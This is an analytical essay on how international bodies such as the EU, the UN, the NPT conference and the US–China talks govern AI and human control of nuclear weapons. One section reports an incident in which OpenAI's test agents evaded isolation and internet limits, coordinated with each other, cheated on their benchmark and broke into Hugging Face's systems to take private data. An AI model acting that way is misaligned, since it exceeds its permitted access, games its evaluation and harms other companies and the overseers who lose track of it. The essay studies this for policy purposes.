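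Of these, only the EU AI Act gives a public authority direct power over an AI developer. Its preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of the most powerful models. Companies that offer such models in Europe must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission can demand changes or have a model taken off the market.

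The UN's own exclusion became stricter as diplomats drafted it. In a June 2025 version of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the earlier agreement from which the panel and the Dialogue came. By 17 July, a new United Nations draft applied the limit to everything the two bodies would do, and the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), kept it. Under the June wording, the scientists might have argued that they could study a commercial model wherever people used it, but now they have to stop when an armed force adopts it.

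Within that limit, the panel could do useful work on loss of control. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and publish a report every year, but the Assembly wanted those reports to be "non-prescriptive". The Dialogue's list of subjects includes "robust human oversight" of AI systems, but the Dialogue normally ends with a summary by its two chairs.

Institutions for discussing military AI are even less developed. The exchange under Resolution 80/58, held in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, was the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Resolution 80/23, on human control of nuclear weapons, is narrower still and covers only their command systems.

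### The break-in at Hugging Face

A month after the Geneva meeting, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using other software as they go. OpenAI gives its own account of the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

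OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards to measure how well they could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, shared what they found with one another, and began looking for the answers to their test on other companies' systems. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, also took part and copied some of the private test data into a public dataset.

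Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel, according to Greenblatt's summary of an outside investigation. OpenAI traces much of their persistence to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most agents had already got the answers by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. It didn't, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

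The incident involved no weapon, armed force or nuclear system. Whether it was loss of control depends on which half of the definition one stresses. OpenAI writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed", and for about a week nobody at the company was controlling what the agents did to Hugging Face. But regaining control was possible and, compared with what people fear from future systems, not very difficult. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, the day a security alert led it to the agents' activity. People had also told these agents to break into software, though not into Hugging Face. The incident is therefore weak evidence that AI will escape control permanently and much stronger evidence that a developer can lose track of its own systems for days.

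The delay in identifying the source is the part most relevant to nuclear weapons. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own tests until 20 July. OpenAI told the public the next day and named the models (OpenAI, 2026). If software like this had got into a country's missile-warning network, officers might have known for days that they were under cyberattack before anyone could tell them that no government had ordered it.

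### Who could have acted?

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the channel or understand what it meant. An outside authority might have asked better questions in June, but only if someone had been required to tell it what the team had seen.

The EU AI Act comes closest to such an obligation. It would probably not have covered the internal model, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. It is more likely to have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe. But the Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that copying some private data did not qualify.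 On the Act's original timetable, the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in.

The Council of Europe's convention has a similar exemption for research, except for tests that may interfere with human rights, possibly including privacy. The United States signed the convention in September 2024, but it binds a country only after ratification, and then it is up to that country's own authorities to act.

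The UN panel could have described the incident in its next report. The Assembly's resolutions on military AI, the Political Declaration and the talks on autonomous weapons did not apply, because no armed force was involved. The incident had nothing to do with the spread or control of nuclear weapons, so an NPT conference or P5 meeting would have had no reason to discuss it, except as a warning about what might happen to the participants' own networks.

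In practice, the two companies handled the incident themselves. OpenAI also invited outside investigators from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the first signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems.

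According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI was more open than nuclear powers are about their command systems. But it chose who could investigate and which week they could examine, and it had no duty to let them in.

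METR has since called for more independent investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A body that only discusses AI governance could not do any of this.

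### If an armed force used the same model

OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the internal model, so no military is likely to use it. But a defence ministry could plausibly buy a model trained in much the same way and use it to sort intelligence for officers who plan nuclear strikes. The head of STRATCOM said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large streams of data. Kimball quotes him in an Arms Control Association speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). In the quoted remark, he does not mention nuclear planning or say whose models the command uses.

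The civilian rules would no longer apply to the ministry's copy. The developer would keep its duties under the EU AI Act for the version it sold to the public, because the Act exempts only exclusively military, defence or national security use. But the Commission would have no authority over what the ministry's copy did, the UN panel could not study it, and the Council of Europe's convention would not cover it.

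Very little would replace those rules. Governments could discuss the case at an exchange like the one in Geneva. If the ministry's country had endorsed the Political Declaration, that country would be expected to be able to switch the system off. The talks on autonomous weapons would not cover software that attacks nothing. The P5 could discuss the case, but only if every member wanted to. The P3's human-control pledge might apply if sorting this intelligence counted as a critical step, but the Lima sentence would not apply.

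The ministry would also lack much of the evidence about its own system. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training then reinforced it. Someone who tested only the finished model might never learn this. The company would hold the training records, and a military buyer would see them only if its contract gave it access.

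### Why nobody has filled the gap

Legal limits are the simplest explanation, and they fit the NPT best. The treaty's commitments cover nuclear weapons and nuclear material. A conference can discuss AI where it raises the risk of nuclear war, but it could not create duties for AI laboratories without amending the treaty. An amendment needs approval from a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's governing board. The UN's limits are much easier to change. The General Assembly wrote the exclusion of military AI into the panel's terms in the summer of 2025, and it is due to consider whether to continue them at its eighty-second session. Governments chose that legal mandate, so it can't be the whole explanation at the UN.

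Consensus rules make new mandates hard to get. In November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The states agreed to spend two more years on a text and to decide later whether it should be binding. A month earlier in the First Committee, which does not need consensus, 163 states had called for negotiations, as the Red Cross noted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But such resolutions are not binding. Resolution 80/58 passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations, and led to a three-day meeting.

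Private ownership is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because treaties bind governments, which can then regulate companies. Inspectors visit privately owned nuclear plants under the NPT and commercial chemical factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI developers differ in how much more they know about their technology than their governments do. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, which appears to be the text of Resolution 79/239, mentions the private sector among the groups that help states understand the subject. That may be realistic, but it means regulators learn about the industry from the companies in it.

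Governments also disagree about which danger matters, and many have more immediate worries than loss of control. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee on economic questions approved a Russian draft on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The sponsors wanted to give developing countries more access to the technology and to prevent a few companies and states from monopolising it. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the draft expressly excludes military use. So Russia, which had called a sentence on human control unnecessary at the NPT conference, was willing to lead on AI at the UN as long as military use was excluded.

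The United States does not want the UN to govern AI. It voted for the resolution on military AI in 2024 and against its successor in 2025, as Klare notes. It said then that deciding the future of AI at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty", but that it welcomed talks with other countries elsewhere. In September 2026 it announced a channel with China, outside the UN, for AI incidents.

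The American refusal probably matters most at present. OpenAI is an American company, and an international body could hardly have obtained its records without the US government's help. But the refusal cannot explain everything. The Assembly also kept the two subjects apart when it created its scientific panel, excluding military AI in a text that no state forced to a vote.

### Should nuclear forums take the subject on?

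These forums have good reasons to refuse to take on the wider risks. The people who attend know about missiles, doctrine and treaty law, and few of them could judge why a training run had encouraged an AI model to cheat. The forums could invite experts, but they would also have to meet far more often. The next NPT conference is due in 2031, while OpenAI's agents took two months to go from their first unauthorised message to breaking into another company.

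The NPT conference has also failed three times in a row over subjects clearly within its remit. Adding the safety of commercial AI would bring in the quarrel over monopolies and access to technology, and give each government another issue on which to withhold agreement until it won a concession elsewhere. The P5 have not yet jointly stated what each has said alone, so they are unlikely to agree on how companies should test their products.

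Making the pledge part of a larger document about uncontrolled AI could also endanger the pledge itself, because a government that disliked the rest would have a reason to reject all of it. China accepted only a very short sentence at Lima. Perry World House sees more room for cooperation where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field, partly because concern about AI has created some momentum there. If that is right, diplomats could waste the opportunity by asking for too much.

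The events of 2026 weaken this last argument, because the sentence in the NPT draft was about as narrow as the one from Lima and still was not adopted.

The arguments about expertise and deadlock are stronger. They are good reasons to keep nuclear diplomats from supervising AI companies, but not for the P5 to ignore an AI system that gets into nuclear command by accident. The P5 already discuss risk reduction, which would cover such a case, and they would not need to agree on why the system had misbehaved.

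### One body for civilian and military AI

The alternative is to stop dividing the subject by who uses the technology, because the same model can serve a bank and an army, and its worst faults may come from training done before either bought it. A single body could follow the model from the laboratory to the command centre, record incidents and warn military users about faults that civilian testers had found. It could also warn civilian users about faults found in military exercises, since the public version might have them too.

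Kimball supports the general idea. In July 2026, he told a meeting of Nobel laureates in Italy that AI and nuclear weapons "can no longer be understood or governed in isolation", a phrase he took from the organisers. But he was talking about AI in nuclear operations, and the phrase does not imply that a single institution should govern both.

Such a body would find it very hard to get into military sites, because of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Its civilian work could suffer too. The UN panel's terms, which exclude armed forces, passed without a vote, while the United States and Russia both voted against Resolution 80/58, which deals with armed forces. Two texts are limited evidence, and the Russian draft of November 2026 shows that governments can also disagree about purely civilian AI. Still, a panel with a military mandate would probably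 have been harder to create.

The nuclear inspection system suggests a compromise. It also separates civilian from military uses, but it has a rule for material that moves from one to the other. A country under full NPT safeguards that wants to take nuclear material out of inspection for a permitted military purpose, such as submarine fuel, must first inform the IAEA and make an arrangement with it. AI has no equivalent rule, but governments could require a developer to hand over a model's incident record and the relevant results of its training before an armed force uses the model. National law could require this without revealing to a rival where the model would go. The comparison is imperfect because uranium leaves the civilian stock when a navy takes it, while a company can sell the same model to any number of buyers. The record is more useful when a model has many buyers, since one investigation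 could inform them all.

An older agreement offers a model for the nuclear side. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities", where this could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty applies whoever caused the interference, so it would also cover interference by an AI system that nobody had directed to act. The agreement requires no inspection, no definition of human control and no shared view of the future of AI, but China is not a party to it.

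## Did the US–China talks of 2026 widen the promise?

China and the United States have no agreement like the 1971 one, but in September 2026 they announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times that year, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The last two meetings produced statements about human control that cover much more than nuclear weapons, though the most relevant one comes from a television interview.

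### The September texts

Economic officials prepared the AI part of the Washington summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that US officials at the meeting proposed a dialogue for notifying each other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent said the risks they discussed included AI agents that behave uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48.

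After the summit each government published its own account, as it had after Lima. China wrote in its readout that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and that "AI must be kept under human control". The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI and does not mean AI beyond human ability.

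The principle of human control appears only in the Chinese passages that Lonergan quotes. The incident channel and the date for more talks appear only in the American passages, as reported by Lonergan and by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. None of these passages mentions nuclear weapons or military AI. At Lima both governments had published nearly the same sentence. This time each published points that the other left out, so none of those points is clearly a joint commitment.

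The Chinese sentence from September is broad enough to cover both chatbots and missile-warning software, and it comes closer to addressing loss of control than the Lima sentence did. But it does not include the Lima promise, because it is about humans controlling AI, while the two presidents at Lima wanted humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could claim that an automatic launch system was under human control because people could switch it off. A president could also make every nuclear decision personally while an AI system in his country's banks operated outside human control.

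The new name could also cause disputes about what the agreement covers. The two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" (SI) for the emerging technologies it covers, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Older rule-based missile-warning software would hardly count as emerging. If that software failed and set off an alert, officials could disagree about whether it was an "SI incident".

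### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Before the November meeting, the Americans moved closer to China's principle. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says the Shenzhen meeting was supposed to advance the dialogue.

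On 20 November, the day after the meeting, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC what Trump and Xi had agreed. He put it in three ways, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

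He introduced the last of these with the words "when it says that both sides agree", as if he were quoting a document. But according to VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement.

China's readout of the talks does not widen the promise. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is close to the September sentence, but the readout presents it as Xi's own remark, separate from the points of agreement it records. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language version also reports that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as fields for more cooperation. Neither version mentions military decisions.

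Trump was vaguer than his Treasury secretary. He told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails". In September, he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

China's silence does not show that Bessent was wrong. Beijing also left the trade truce, rare earths and its promised farm purchases out of the readout, as *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) points out. Human control of weapons is already Chinese policy, so Xi would have had little reason to refuse. But perhaps Xi made his general remark about AI, Trump agreed, and Bessent later gave it a military meaning. The two presidents probably discussed the subject, but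 nobody outside the room can know what words they used or whether they meant them as an agreement.

### The declaration with Putin

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting and issued a joint text. Its four points, given in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concern UN reform, supplies of petroleum products, the immunity of state officials before international courts, and nuclear war. The last point reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It does not mention AI or human control.

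All three governments had already published some version of the human-control pledge, so they could have included it by adding one clause. There is no evidence that anyone suggested this. The omission is more noticeable because the leaders, meeting without Britain and France, repeated the P5's sentence about nuclear war without the explanatory text that Thomas Countryman had expected.

The promised dialogue could still cover AI. China has always refused three-way talks on cutting nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, but the size of an arsenal has no bearing on who decides to use it. However, the three leaders set no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with their decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

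### Was there a November round?

The public record does not show whether the SI dialogue met in November as planned. In October, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that a round was expected during or around the Shenzhen summit. Neither the Chinese readout nor the three-way declaration reports one.

The new US–China Board of Trade, another body from the earlier summits, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, China's Commerce Ministry announced on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments could easily have presented a similar meeting on AI as a success, so the lack of an announcement makes it a little less likely that one took place. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange they promised.

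### Lima and Shenzhen compared

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions in general, or only "major" operations |
| What humans must do | Control the decision | Be "involved" |
| Text | A nearly identical sentence in both governments' readouts | None published |
| Who stated it | Both governments | Bessent, in an interview |
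| Definitions | None | None |

The Shenzhen formula covers far more than the Lima sentence, but it is much less well documented. If a Chinese official denied that Xi had agreed to it, an American diplomat could cite only Bessent's interview, whereas for Lima the diplomat could cite China's own foreign ministry.

The wording is also weaker than at Lima, where the promise was that humans would control the decision. In the first of Bessent's versions, SI makes the decisions and humans are "involved". That word could describe an officer who watches a screen while a system selects and attacks targets, or the commander who switched the system on that morning.

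How much the formula covers depends on the version. A drone that picks its own target makes a military decision, so the first version would require a person to be involved. The other two would not, because one drone strike is not a "major" operation. A program that ranks a president's options for nuclear retaliation may also be making a military decision when it drops an option. On that reading, the first version comes close to the P3's promise of human involvement in the steps that inform the president. The other two would not limit what the program does, as long as the president gave the order.

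Using nuclear weapons is a major military action, so all three versions would rule out a launch with no human involved at any stage. The Lima promise is narrower but still useful, because it calls for human control, while Bessent called only for human involvement.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their enemies. If the two governments leave these limits undefined, he said, commanders under wartime pressure might come to rely on AI recommendations. He also thought there were too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

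### The proposals of Sisson and Jiang

A more precise version of the promise was available before the Washington summit. In September, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the proposals.

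Sisson proposes that only humans have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or other strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell an accident from an order. The human-control pledges do not cover this case, because they restrict only what AI may do inside a country's own chain of command.

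Her rule would still allow a person to order such attacks, and officers who are losing contact with their warning satellites would find a deliberate attack at least as alarming as an accidental one. The rule could even make accidents harder to explain, because if both governments had promised that only people could start these attacks, a government that detected one would have more reason to believe that somebody in the rival capital had ordered it.

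Jiang's version is stricter in one respect, since he wants explicit red lines. One would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, which roughly repeats the existing promise. A new one would bar it from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

He also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Bessent's word "involved" shows why this matters. But agreeing on a definition will take work. According to Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue needed two parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, to be sure what the other side meant, even though they had chosen to talk to each other and had no government positions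 to defend.

His last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. Suppose one country's defensive AI reacts automatically to suspicious activity on a network, and another country mistakes the reaction for an attack and retaliates. The first country could call to explain that the action was accidental or unauthorised, or that officers were still investigating it. The hotline would also address the problem with Sisson's rule, because a government could use it to explain an attack that it had promised could not happen.

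Chinese officials might not answer a hotline in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has pointed out that they refused American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Beijing might get round this by authorising its officers in advance to receive messages and pass them to their superiors without replying, since this requires much less authority than answering for the country.

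Neither government had endorsed any of these proposals when they appeared. If Bessent's account is right, the presidents have since loosely accepted the idea, but not the parts that would make it usable: a list of forbidden targets, a definition and a hotline.

### Judging the talks as confidence-building measures

Lonergan argues for judging the September arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. The arrangements would not limit what either country builds or change the balance of power, and nobody could verify or enforce them. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals' conduct easier to interpret and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union used them during the Cold War while continuing to compete.

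The idea of applying them to military AI is older than these talks. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, warned that AI could destabilise relations between states even if it worked properly. Chinese and American scholars had suggested that combat might become too fast for humans to control. The Chinese scholars called this a battlefield "singularity", and some of the Americans called it "hyperwar".

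Lonergan's standard is the right one for the dialogue and the channel. It rules out some unfair objections, such as the complaint that the two countries are still rivals. A US rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. That would be a bad sign for a technology-sharing treaty, but warning arrangements exist for countries that do not trust each other. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, also thinks the dialogue could build confidence, though he suspects September's modest results were already close to the most the relationship would allow.

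But the Shenzhen formula does not meet this standard especially well. A confidence-building measure has to give the other side information it can use. If a country promises to announce its missile tests, its rival knows what to expect and can notice when an announcement is missing. Bessent's formula has no such effect, because an outside observer would see the same military operation whether or not a human was involved in launching it. The incident channel could do better once it exists, but that will depend first on whether anyone uses it.

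Even a conversation about risks could help. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that such talks were the "low-hanging fruit", and others said that exchanging information about recent incidents would show that both sides were serious. But the two governments may have different worries. Lonergan notes that China considers AI a risk to the Communist Party's hold on power as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore want to report, or complain about, incidents that Washington would regard as free speech.

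One practical obstacle is that the two governments assign responsibility for AI differently. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department works on both AI and nuclear weapons. Washington divides AI among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, and the Treasury has been the most visible US participant in these talks. A Chinese diplomat who wanted to connect the SI dialogue with nuclear command might therefore not know which US office to contact.

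### Could the channel handle an AI system that nobody controls?

A channel between the two governments could in principle carry a warning about a commercial AI system that had escaped its developer's control and entered a military network. Such a warning would fit the subject of the talks, since Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled agents before the Washington summit and the term "SI incidents" is not limited to armed forces. The NPT and the UN bodies have no similar opening for raising such a case.

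The channel has been announced, but the White House has not yet named the offices that will run it, the date it will open or the incidents that will justify using it. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Sisson would include deliberate attacks as well as accidents during AI research, and she wants the two leaders to be told quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command.

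The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have met Triolo's threshold if the victim had been a Chinese company. It might not have met Chan's, since the agents took some data but did no physical damage. The warning would also have been slow, because a government cannot report a break-in that the company has not yet noticed. Triolo says both countries would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and would then need technical staff to assess the reports.

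In the first hour of a nuclear crisis, Washington might be able to say only that it had not ordered the intrusion and was looking for the source, which a government that had ordered it would also say. To be believed, the Americans might have to hand over the agents' activity records, which could reveal how the best American models work. Triolo therefore thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

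This is a reason to prefer his low threshold. If Washington had promptly reported several embarrassing accidents by American companies, Beijing would have some reason to believe it when it reported a dangerous one. If the channel were kept for emergencies, its first message would arrive when the other side had most reason to suspect a lie. But a low threshold would require each country to regularly share information about its weaknesses, which neither has yet shown any wish to do.

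Even if the channel worked well, it would have two limits. First, it would only carry information, and a warning does not stop an AI system that has copied itself onto computers in both countries. The two governments did not promise in the September announcement to help each other shut down such a system. Second, the channel would connect only those two governments. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government health data portals, and neither the United States nor China would have to tell Australia anything.
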